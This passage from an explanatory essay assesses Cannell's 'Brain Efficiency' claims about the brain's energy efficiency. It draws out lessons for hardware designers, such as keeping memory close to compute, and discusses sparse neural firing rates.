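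Cannell could avoid this by showing that the brain's tasks leave too little time to recover the energy. Moving charge through a resistance faster wastes more energy, so the minimum energy needed rises with speed. But neurons take about a millisecond to fire, and electronic switches can work a million times faster. A machine with that much time for each step is well placed to move charge slowly and recover energy.

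The claim that Cannell fell back on is weaker, requiring only that the design and materials ratios multiply to less than about ten, as they would if, for example, each were about three. This could be true for machines that are as small as the brain and use thin wires. Confirming it would require finding the best irreversible device for one of the brain's tasks, and evidence from evolution doesn't help with that.

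### What a hardware designer can still learn

A design ratio near 1 would still be useful to someone building computers, because it would mean that the brain's features are good solutions to the problems cells face, and some of those problems also affect chips. The organiser of the prize contest grew more sceptical of Cannell's physics but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

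The clearest lesson is to keep memory close to where the computing happens. *Brain Efficiency* considers an artificial network as large as the brain, with 10¹⁵ bits of stored connection strengths in memory chips about 3 centimetres from the processor. Reading all of them once would take almost 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. Only its neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those, so by the same arithmetic moving them would take about 30 watts.

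This lesson holds whether or not the disputed limit is right, because Cannell's energy per millimetre is close to what wires on real chips use. How far it applies depends on how people use the machine. A data centre can fetch a connection strength once and apply it to many users' requests at the same time, which divides the energy of fetching it among them. A robot that runs one network for itself can't do this, so it has more to gain from copying the brain.

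The brain also shows that about 20 watts is enough for human thought, whether the brain is perfectly efficient or extremely wasteful. The minimum power needed is therefore no more than about 20 watts, but this doesn't establish how much less a machine could use.

Other features of the brain depend on quantities that are different in hardware. In Levy and Baxter's model of sparse firing, the best firing rate depends on how much more energy a spike uses than silence. With a ratio of 190, a neuron should fire in about 2% of time steps. If a signal in some chip used only five times as much energy as silence, the best rate in the same model would be about 25%. Copying the cortex's actual rate of 0.8% would then give only about a sixth as much information per joule as the 25% rate.
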